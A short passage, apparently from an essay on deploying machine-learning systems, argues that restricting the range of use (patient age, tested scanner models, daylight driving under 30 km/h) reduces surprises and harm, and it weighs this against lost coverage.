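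Narrowing the range of use reduces both the number of surprises and the harm they can do. The hospital could limit the system to adults and to two scanner models that it has tested. The pedestrian detector could operate only in daylight and at speeds up to 30 km/h, at which the car can stop in a much shorter distance. Like Waymo's freeway ban, these limits do not depend on the uncertainty signal, because simple software can enforce them using the patient's age, the scanner's serial number or the car's speed. They also reduce coverage, and if coverage falls below the lowest useful level, the system is not ready for use.
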